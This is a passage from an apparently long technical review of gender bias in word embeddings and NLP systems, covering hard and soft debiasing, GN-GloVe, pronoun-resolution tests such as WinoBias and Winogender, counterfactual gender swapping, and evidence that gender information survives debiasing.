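ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root gives each new vector a length of 1. In the example, μ is (0.1, 0.7, 0), ν is (0, 0.7, 0), and the square root of 1 − 0.49 is about 0.714. "She" moves to (0.714, 0.7, 0) and "he" to (−0.714, 0.7, 0). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with both words.

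This always works because, after equalising, the two words of a pair differ only along g. A neutralised word has no component along g, so its inner product with that difference is zero. Its inner products with the two words are therefore equal. Its distances to them are equal too, because the distance between vectors of length 1 depends only on their inner product.

To handle "male" and "female", the program decides whether each word in a pair gets a plus or a minus by comparing it with the pair's average instead of with zero. Both words lie on the female side of g in the Google News embedding, perhaps because writers tend to use "male" in phrases like "male nurse". If the program compared them with zero, both would get a plus and end up with the same vector, and the embedding could no longer solve "father is to male as mother is to female". "Female" lies further out than "male", so it gets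 the plus and "male" gets the minus.

Equalising also removes differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Someone can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, so a program that predicts text should give "grandfather" a higher probability in that context.

The guarantee covers only the listed pairs. With any other pair, a neutralised "nurse" can still be closer to one word than to the other, by as much as it was at 0.48 and 0.64. The proof also doesn't cover how similar two neutral words are to each other. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg reported in *Lipstick on a Pig* that stereotyped words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

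### Soft debiasing

For uses in which equalising would do too much damage, the 2016 paper offers a gentler method. Soft debiasing applies one linear transformation T to every word vector and chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W is the table of all the word vectors, N is the part of it that holds the neutral words, and the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term measures how much T changes the inner products between words, and so the meanings they represent. The second measures how much of the gender direction remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the researchers used 0.2.

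Halving the first coordinate in the three-number example, as one possible T, illustrates the trade-off. After rescaling, the similarity of "nurse" is 0.82 with "she" and 0.58 with "he", so the gap has shrunk from 0.71 to 0.24. But the similarity between "she" and "he" has risen from 0 to 0.58, because T acts on the pronouns as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that a large λ would remove the gender component from the neutral words entirely, just as neutralising does. But with tens of thousands of neutral words pointing in many different directions, no single T could do that without also removing the gender component from "mother" and "father".

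Solving the problem directly would require a table with a row and a column for every word, or 160 billion entries for a vocabulary of 400,000. The researchers showed that the first term can be computed using only a 300-by-300 table that summarizes the vocabulary, which is small enough for an ordinary computer to handle.

### What the tests found

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their analogy experiment on the altered vectors. Before debiasing, at least six crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 she–he pairs stereotypical. After hard debiasing, the share was 6% of 150 new pairs. With a threshold of five votes, it fell from 25% to 9%. The workers judged about as many pairs appropriate as before, and the altered vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Soft debiasing removed fewer of the stereotypes.

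The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the program has equalised the pronouns, the difference between "he" and "she" lies exactly along g. The difference between two neutralised words is at right angles to g and scores zero, so "nurse" and "surgeon" can't appear as a pair in the new list, however strongly the rest of their vectors still link them to women and men. All nine pairs that remained stereotypical, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and diva–superstar, contain a word from the list of 218. That list probably also explains why the program now produced "elephant" and "lion" as a she–he analogy, since "lion" had kept its gender component and "elephant" had lost its own.

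The researchers also checked whether the vectors were still useful. Two standard tests compare cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar words are, and a third uses analogy puzzles.

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies (MSR) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

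The scores barely changed, and on the full embedding of 3 million entries, none changed by more than a point. Soft debiasing left stereotypes in place, and on these tests it had little advantage to offset that. According to the paper's abstract, applications can use the new vectors without amplifying gender bias, but the researchers didn't test any application.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked indirect bias only by example. After hard debiasing, "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" among the five occupations closest to softball. This is an improvement, though "bookkeeper" fell only from second place to fourth. They call such changes promising, but they can't confirm them with β, their measure of indirect bias, because it is zero for any two neutralised words.

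Later uses of the methods had mixed results. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Bordia and Bowman reduced bias in models that predict the next word with the soft approach in 2019. That year, Sahlgren and Olsson applied hard debiasing to Swedish embeddings but did not get the desired effect on the tasks they tried.

### GN-GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that hard debiasing carries the classifier's mistakes about which words are gendered into the vectors, and that removing gender completely discards information essential in fields such as medicine and social science. The team, which included Kai-Wei Chang from the 2016 group, proposed GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), a method that trains new vectors and keeps gender information in a separate part of each vector.

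In GN-GloVe a word's vector w has a main part u, which is supposed to be neutral, and one extra number z for gender. Training minimises the sum

J = J(G) + 0.8 J(D) + 0.8 J(E)

The first term is GloVe's usual objective:

J(G) = Σ f(X(i,j)) [w(i)·c(j) + b(i) + b(j) − log X(i,j)]²

The symbols are the same as in the earlier account of GloVe, and f sets the weight of each pair. This term makes the vectors fit the text.

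The second term pushes the gender numbers of male and female words apart:

J(D) = −|Σ z(male words) − Σ z(female words)|

Because of the minus sign, J falls as the two totals separate. The program keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1 so that the totals can't separate without limit. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes the squared distance between each male word's z and 1, and between each female word's z and −1.

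The third term keeps gender out of the main part of the neutral words:

J(E) = Σ (v·u)²

The sum is over the neutral words, and v is the average difference between the main parts of the vectors for male words and those for their female counterparts. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data because the vectors change during training.

GN-GloVe needs no separate classifier, but it still needs word lists. Zhao and colleagues used WordNet definitions to sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words. The vectors also still contain stereotypes. In the extra coordinate, "housekeeper" and "doctor" lean towards different genders, so anyone who wants neutral vectors has to drop that coordinate before using them.

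The researchers trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the English Wikipedia and hard-debiased a copy of the GloVe embeddings. They then measured the average projection of occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The average was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for the main part of GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for the hard-debiased copy (76% lower).

GN-GloVe did better on a test that Zhao and colleagues devised of whether an embedding distinguishes gender definitions from gender stereotypes. Each of the 440 questions has four word pairs, such as waiter–waitress, doctor–nurse, dog–cat and cup–lid, and the program must pick the one most like he–she. The right answer is always the pair that differs in gender by definition, here waiter–waitress.

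| Definitional pair chosen | GloVe | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 questions | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| The 40 questions with unseen pairs | 57.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

GN-GloVe's 97.7% score comes mostly from word pairs it was trained to separate. The questions draw on 22 definitional pairs, and 20 of those were seed words in training, where J(D) forced them apart. GN-GloVe answered every question about those 20 pairs correctly. The other two pairs account for 40 questions, and it got 30 of them right. The improvement from 57.5% to 75% on these questions is still useful, but it amounts to seven questions about two pairs of words. Hard debiasing fell to 25% on the same questions, which fits the first of the two objections. This would happen if the procedure had mistaken these words for neutral ones and removed their gender.

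On standard benchmarks, GN-GloVe scored about two points lower than ordinary GloVe on analogies and slightly higher on most similarity tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, and 15.7 with hard debiasing. Hard debiasing, the older and simpler method, was therefore at least as good at reducing bias, both in the vectors and in this task, but GN-GloVe better preserved the gender of words like "waitress".

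Sun and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to extend either method to languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, every noun has a gender, whether or not it refers to a person.

### Whether to edit vectors at all

Some researchers thought debiasing word embeddings was a mistake. In July 2016, soon after the hard-debiasing paper appeared, Bryson (2016), one of the three researchers behind WEAT, asked on a blog who should decide what machines' language should become. Bryson accepted that people who hear enough "good" usage from machines might come to talk and even think differently, possibly for the better. But academics, editors and bodies like the Académie française have traditionally led deliberate changes in language, and now technology companies would set the norms. Bryson preferred to give people measurements they could use to change their culture knowingly, and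 called the alternative "injected subliminal cultural change".

That August, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made a fuller case in the first draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness". They wrote that prejudice in a system that learns from human culture "cannot be entirely eliminated from the system, but rather must be compensated for". They argued that embeddings absorb every bias in the language, not just those somebody has thought to list. Ideas of what counts as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures. The researchers had found that embeddings reproduce the human tendency to stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and they asked who should decide whether that needs correcting.

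The best argument from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues is that whether a program should use the association between gender and occupation depends on its purpose. A program that assesses job applicants should not use it, but a program that reads historical job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work needs it. Deleting the association from the vectors removes it for both programs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the system's representation of the world unchanged and controlling how it acts, much as people with implicit biases can follow an explicit rule to treat others fairly. They conceded that this doesn't translate into a straightforward algorithm and would take a long research programme involving ethicists and cognitive scientists.

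They also claimed that debiasing must damage the vectors. Narayanan put this most starkly, writing that "bias is meaning" in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the comments, Hal Daumé III replied that "doctor" may be correlated with "male" without "male" being part of its meaning, and that the slogan seemed true only by definition. Bryson granted that the slogan might go too far, but maintained that a word's meaning is nothing more than people's expectations about its use.

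Hard debiasing lowered benchmark scores by at most 0.4 points, which is evidence against the strong claim that damage is inevitable. But those benchmarks measure whether similar words have similar vectors. Their scores would hardly change if the embedding lost the information that most nurses are women, which the program reading old job advertisements needs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, the suggestion that one should debias society and leave the embeddings alone. They answered that software increasingly depends on embeddings and should at least not make matters worse. Their advice to "err on the side of neutrality" is in effect advice to make the debiased embedding the default. The default matters more than what an expert could do with an embedding, because most people who download one will use it unchanged.

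Schmidt took up the same point in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (August 2016). He suggested that the Princeton and Bath group might only mean that engineers should debias vectors when they use them, not before distributing them. He found that reasonable in principle but thought that in most cases nobody would do it. He also argued that engineers don't need a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine needs debiasing, and that telling them to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He doubted that embeddings contain meaning in any deep sense, and he saw no harm in making them work better if they are just a compressed table of word counts.

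The version of the WEAT paper published in *Science* in 2017 no longer contained the attack on debiasing. Caliskan and colleagues now called the two projects "complementary" and suggested that explicit rules of behaviour could come from fair-classification research or from separate modules. But in *Biased bots*, a Princeton Engineering news release about the article, Narayanan still advised against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the biases in language. Two years later, Sun and colleagues described the question as open to debate.

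GN-GloVe is a partial compromise because it keeps gender information in one coordinate, which users who don't need it can drop. But this works only if the information is confined to that coordinate, just as hard debiasing works only if gender information lies along g. The 2016 draft also proposed choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, a remedy that doesn't depend on the geometry of the vectors.

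## 2018 to 2019: swapping gender in training text and testing on language tasks

Unprejudiced text is hard to find, but anyone with a list of gendered words can rewrite a corpus so that women and men appear in the same roles, and several teams tried this in 2018. They also moved from intrinsic measures such as WEAT, which come from a model's internal vectors or word probabilities, to mostly extrinsic measures, which come from a system's outputs on a task. Pronouns were a convenient place to look for stereotypes in those outputs.

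### Two tests with pronouns

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Take these two sentences:

- The carpenter thanked the librarian because she had found the missing plans.
- The carpenter thanked the librarian because he had found the missing plans.

In both sentences, we can tell that the librarian found the plans because people thank those who have helped them. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant. But a program that has learned to associate librarians with women and carpenters with men will easily interpret the first sentence correctly and may link "he" to the carpenter in the second.

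Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 sentences of this kind and called the collection WinoBias. The sentences use 40 occupations, from carpenter, where 2% of American workers were women, to secretary, where 95% were. A sentence is stereotypical if the pronoun refers to someone in an occupation dominated by that gender, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. Working out who the pronoun refers to takes knowledge of the world in some sentences, like the pair above, and only grammar in others. In "The carpenter called the librarian and asked him for a map", "him" can't be the carpenter, because the sentence would then need "himself".

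The team tested a system built on hand-written rules, a statistical system and a neural network. All three did better on the stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 F-score points. On the sentences that require world knowledge, the neural network, then the best published system, scored 76.0 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) released a similar test, Winogender, in the same month, in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Its 720 sentences each mention one person by occupation and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger, and come in versions with "he", "she" and "they". Ten crowd workers judged whom the pronoun referred to in each sentence, and the majority gave the intended answer for 718 of them. The programs were much less consistent. Changing the pronoun from male to female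 changed a rule-based system's answer in 68% of sentence pairs, a statistical system's in 28% and a neural system's in 13%.

Winogender also showed how a program can exaggerate a gender imbalance. Women were 38.5% of American managers, but only about 5% of the mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female, and none of the three systems ever identified a manager as a woman. A program that has to pick one answer can pick the more common gender every time, even when the imbalance is modest.

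The WinoBias sentences were written to leave out the clues that usually show whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated texts, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. So the WinoBias gap is good evidence that the system had learned a stereotype, but a poor estimate of how often the stereotype causes errors in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues describe another test, GAP, which uses 4,454 real Wikipedia passages. But its male and female passages are not matched pairs, so one set may be harder than the other.

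Rudinger and colleagues also warn that their test can reveal bias but can't prove its absence. Even a finding of bias can be unreliable if the test sentences are flawed. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) later found that Winogender contains typing errors and sentences that break its own rules, and that it tends to treat different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. Every system they tested had more trouble with object forms such as "him" than with other forms, so a comparison that mixes the forms can make an effect of grammar look like gender bias.

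### How much of the gap the remedies removed

Part of the problem came from OntoNotes, the dataset used to train the systems. Over 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and its male mentions are more than twice as likely as its female mentions to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "E1", made a copy of the text with the genders swapped, and trained the systems on both versions. Separately, they replaced the neural network's GloVe vectors with hard-debiased vectors.

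| Changes to the neural network | Gap where world knowledge decides | Gap where grammar decides | Score on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Codes for names | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Codes and debiased embeddings | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Codes and gender swapping | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

On the sentences that require world knowledge, debiased embeddings removed 70% of the original gap, swapping removed 78%, and the two together removed 96%, though the codes account for some of each figure. With both methods, the score on stereotypical sentences fell from 76.0 to 63.9 and the score on the others rose from 49.4 to 62.8, as one would expect if the program stopped using gender to guess and lost the answers it had guessed correctly.

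The results are less favorable on the half of WinoBias that the team had kept for a final test. On sentences where grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores shrank from 11.3 points to 0.4, but almost entirely because the stereotypical score fell from 88.6 to 78.4. The anti-stereotypical score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0. The team reports no significant loss of performance, yet the average of the two scores dropped by almost five points.

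The best remedy also depends on where a system gets its stereotypes. The statistical system used a list of how often each noun phrase occurs in male and female contexts. Balancing those counts cut its gap on the world-knowledge sentences from 9.1 points to 0.2, while swapping gender in the training text cut it only to 7.7.

### Gender swapping as an algorithm

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, developed the same idea independently and gave it a general form, which they called counterfactual data augmentation. Let D be a training set of texts x with correct answers y, and let c be a function that exchanges the gendered words in a text. The new training set is

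D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

For every example in the training data, a program adds a copy with the genders swapped and the label unchanged. If the data contains "The nurse left because she was tired", with a label that links "she" to the nurse, the copy links "he" to the nurse. "Nurse" then occurs equally often with each pronoun, so a model trained on the data can no longer improve its predictions by associating nurses with women. This method doesn't require finding a gender direction or deciding which words are neutral.

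The function c uses a dictionary of 124 gendered word pairs, such as king–queen and actor–actress, which Lu and colleagues compiled by hand. To keep sentences grammatical, it replaces "her" with "him" or "his" depending on its part of speech. It leaves a gendered word unchanged if the word refers to someone with a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

To measure bias, they compared a system's scores for matched sentences, such as "The doctor ran because he was late" and the same sentence with "she". They averaged the difference for each occupation, then averaged the absolute values across occupations. In the neural network that Zhao and colleagues had also used, swapping reduced this measure by 66%, using debiased embeddings reduced it by 32%, and doing both reduced it by 83%. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

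Another system kept adjusting its word vectors while it learned the task. Debiasing the vectors before training reduced bias by only 15%, because the system relearned most of it from the stereotypes still in the text. Debiasing them after training reduced bias by 69% but lowered accuracy by three points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old vectors. Swapping gender in the training text reduced bias by 68% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results are the best argument from the period for editing data instead of vectors.

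Lu and colleagues also tested a small language model, a program that predicts the next word. Debiasing its vectors after training ruined it, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 83 to 1,128. Plain swapping, without the two refinements, left perplexity almost unchanged and reduced bias by 85%, though the bias was small to begin with. On average, an occupation was only about 5.5% more probable after words for one gender than after words for the other. The test also favours swapping, because it exchanges the same kinds of words as the training method, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect plain swapping to do well on it.

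### Classifiers that react to a word

Classifiers that detect abuse can flag a comment just because it names a group of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

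The word "gay" has no obvious counterpart to swap in, so the team instead added 4,620 non-toxic Wikipedia passages containing the overrepresented words. This was enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each word into line with the rest of the data. They balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. On artificial sentences built from about fifty identity words, the variation in false-positive rates fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages increased it by 5%, so the choice of text mattered, not just the amount. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

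Dixon and colleagues distinguish such a bias from unfair treatment. If a website deletes every comment the classifier flags, people who write about being gay lose their comments. But if moderators review flagged comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, those people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied this approach to gender. Their classifiers, trained on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist. To measure this bias, the researchers generated 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman". They then compared the genders' rates of false positives (harmless sentences flagged as abusive) and false negatives (abusive sentences missed) by adding up how far each gender's rate was from the overall rate.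 Because each gender had the same number of sentences, this sum equals the gap between the two genders' rates.

They compared debiased embeddings, gender swapping and extra training data. To test the extra data, they trained a classifier first on 60,000 tweets that other researchers had collected more systematically, then on the sexism data. The table gives the results for one type of neural network, with gaps in percentage points. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random abusive text higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

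| Remedy | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | AUC, real tweets | AUC, generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.887 | 0.633 |
| Debiased embeddings | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.882 | 0.658 |
| Gender swapping | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.879 | 0.657 |
| Extra training data | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.874 | 0.761 |
| Debiased embeddings and swapping | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

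Debiased embeddings did almost nothing on their own, and they widened the false-positive gap in all three types of network the team tried. This is unsurprising because hard debiasing deliberately keeps "woman" distinct from "man", and "woman" was the word that triggered the classifier. Swapping put "man" into the sexist tweets as often as "woman", so the difference between the two words no longer helped the classifier identify sexism.

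The classifier with the smallest gaps had an AUC of 0.667 on the generated sentences. It treated the genders almost equally but was bad at recognising abuse of either. Using all three remedies gave slightly larger gaps and a far better classifier on these sentences, but lowered AUC on real tweets by 0.033. The results also varied by type of network. In another type, debiased embeddings and swapping together still left gaps of 9.6 and 15.7 points.

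### Spinsters of Science

Swapping words from a list without regard to context can produce nonsense. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a swapped biography in which Frank "received his Spinster of Science". The paper's alternative, a language model that rewrites the text, restored the Bachelor of Science but changed a second bachelor's degree to a master's. Sun and colleagues give "he gave birth" as another result of blind swapping, and note that doubling the training data lengthens training. Like GN-GloVe, swapping also requires retraining.

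First names can cause the method to strengthen a stereotype it should remove. Suppose a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he". Lu and colleagues' rule keeps "he" in the copy because it refers to a named person, so the combined corpus links "he" with "executive" twice. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in *It's All in the Name* and proposed swapping the names too.

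Each name needs a fixed partner. The researchers took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by frequency and by how strongly each name belongs to one gender. If "Taylor", which men and women share, were paired with "John", a male Taylor would become John and the name would still be a man's. If the very common "James" became the rare "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts written about men and become a new marker of masculinity. A standard matching algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance on the two criteria. Another program checks whether a word like "Rose" or "Mark" is being used as a name.

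They also stopped duplicating the corpus. In a doubled corpus, almost every word occurs an even number of times, which is unlike natural text and might distort the vectors. Their version, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gender in each document with probability one half. Swapping a whole document at once keeps its names and pronouns consistent.

In word2vec vectors trained on newswire and on Wikipedia, hard debiasing reduced WEAT scores slightly more than swapping did, but it damaged legitimate gender information. On analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, the best version of hard debiasing had an error rate of 27.1% on newswire, compared with 9.3% for untreated vectors and even lower rates for the swapping methods. Swapping with names was the only method that substantially broke up the clusters of stereotypically male and female words. It reduced a measure of the clusters'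 purity by 58% on newswire and 39% on Wikipedia, compared with 11% and 1% for hard debiasing with the same list of names. Even so, on Wikipedia a classifier could recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the words tested.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues concede that every method they compared depends on word pairs. Swapping "manager" for "manageress" implies that a manager is a man, "uterus" has no male counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

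### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. Changing only the noun makes the sentence ungrammatical. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) presented a program that avoids this. It analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, works out which other words must change, and generates the new forms.

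For the third step, it gives each possible assignment m of grammatical tags (masculine singular, feminine singular and so on) a probability proportional to

Π φ(m(i)) ψ(m(i), m(j))

The product runs over the grammatical links between words i and j. The factor ψ is large when two linked words agree as they should, and training sets it from annotated sentences. The factor φ equals a number α greater than 1 if a word keeps its old tag and 1 otherwise, which discourages needless changes. Suppose α is 3, and ψ is 10 when an article agrees with its noun and 1 when it doesn't. Once the noun is "ingeniera", keeping "el" scores 3 × 1 = 3 and changing it to "la" scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the article changes. "Es" stays the same because it has no gender.

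The program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but many of those words needed no change. It found about 74% of the gender tags that should have changed in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change only "ingeniero" because it can't detect that both nouns refer to one person.

The team then trained language models for Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, each on a million Wikipedia sentences. Their method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the masculine phrase had a higher log-probability than the feminine one, and their method reduced the difference from 3.7 to 2.0. Plain swapping left the difference about the same and made the incorrect "el ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct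 "el ingeniero bueno". Their method preserved grammar less well in Hebrew, where the program made more mistakes.

### Context-aware swapping

Large language models have since made it possible to rewrite a whole sentence instead of exchanging words. Models trained further on crude swapped sentences also become worse at language, and Parihar, Parde and colleagues used a large language model to address this problem in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026). Their program first swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then has Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase each sentence with more context. To filter the results, it samples several rephrasings, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how uncertain the smaller model being debiased is about which meaning applies. It discards the 30% of sentences with the most uncertainty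 and trains the smaller model on the rest.

The team tried this on BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, all small by current standards, the largest having about a billion parameters. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of test sentences, measure how often a model rates a stereotypical text as more likely than an anti-stereotypical one, and 50% means no preference. The fluency score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful continuation as more likely than a meaningless one.

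| Model and training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, context-aware swapping | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, context-aware swapping | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

The main gain is in fluency. Plain swapping lowered BERT's fluency score by more than 11 points, while context-aware swapping lowered it by about one. Stereotype scores improved only slightly over plain swapping, and GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score was marginally worse. These are intrinsic measures, and researchers came to dispute whether such scores predict behaviour on tasks. Parihar and colleagues also tested BERT and GPT-2 on tasks. Context-aware swapping did better than plain swapping when BERT judged whether sentences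 had similar meanings, but the two methods performed about equally for both models in classifying occupations from biographies and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

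## 2019: gender information that survived removal

Hard debiasing brings the direct bias of neutral words to zero by construction, so a low direct-bias score can't show whether an embedding still contains gender information. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg looked for that information in the similarities between neutral words, which both hard debiasing and GN-GloVe leave largely intact. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". People associate these jobs with women, so a program might be able to infer a word's stereotype from its neighbours.

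### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg tested the vectors the two teams had released, the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe. They left out the words each team had listed as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". They defined the original bias of every other word as its projection onto the difference between "he" and "she" in untreated vectors, then checked whether they could still detect that bias in the treated vectors.

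The clustering experiment used the 500 words with the strongest original bias towards women and the 500 with the strongest bias towards men. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divided these 1,000 words into two groups without being given gender labels. It looks for the division that keeps the words in each group as close as possible to the group's average.

They also counted how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias, both for the vocabulary in general and for a list of professions. Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested whether it could predict if each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female.

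| Experiment | Google News, untreated | Google News, hard debiasing | GloVe, untreated | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matches their gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of bias with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Unseen words that the classifier got right | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

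Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. Hard debiasing removed some gender information, since the classifier's error rate rose from under 2% to 11%, but most of it remained. The clusters matched gender less well in GN-GloVe than in the hard-debiased vectors, yet the classifier did better on GN-GloVe. This can happen because k-means finds only the broadest division among the words, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn a subtler one.

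In their last experiment, Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three WEAT comparisons that concern gender. They used men's and women's first names in all three because both removal methods give special treatment to words such as "girl" and "brother". The p-values for career–family, maths–arts and science–arts were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.00008, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but p-values don't measure how strong the associations were. In July 2026, Cafferata and Beiró's *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing* reported the test statistic for names with career and family words, using a different set of GloVe vectors. Hard debiasing reduced it from 1.27 to 0.60, about half its original value.

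### How gender survives

A word's embedding can have no direct bias and still reveal the word's gender. For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers per word, and the first is the word's component along the gender direction. Hard debiasing deletes the first number and rescales the remaining vector to length 1.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
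| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| boss | (−0.6, −0.64, −0.48) | (0, −0.8, −0.6) |

Direct bias falls from 0.6 to zero. But the second number is still positive for the two jobs that people associate with women and negative for the other two, so its sign separates the two groups perfectly. The second number might reflect how often writers use words like "caring" and "friendly" about a job, and the third might reflect whether the job involves a uniform.

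K-means would separate these words by gender even without gender labels, because it looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance. If it groups "nurse" with "receptionist" and "captain" with "boss", each word lies 0.6 from its group's average, and the total is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Grouping by uniform, with "nurse" and "captain" together, gives a larger total of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. Each word's neighbours also stay in the same order. The similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" falls from 0.54 to 0.28, but that is still higher than its similarity to "captain", which is −0.28.

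George, Chew and Needell (2023) explain in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* how real text produces such a pattern. If writers mostly mention male engineers, and more often call an engineer handsome when he is a man, "engineer" and "handsome" will occur together more often than they would if half the engineers were women. This happens even in sentences without a pronoun, because the engineer is still more likely to be a man. Making "engineer" equally close to "he" and "she" doesn't undo its extra closeness to "handsome".

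### A theorem in favour of projection

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, under certain conditions, deleting gender directions from word vectors is equivalent to training the vectors on an unbiased corpus. This seems to contradict the evidence that gender information survives removal.

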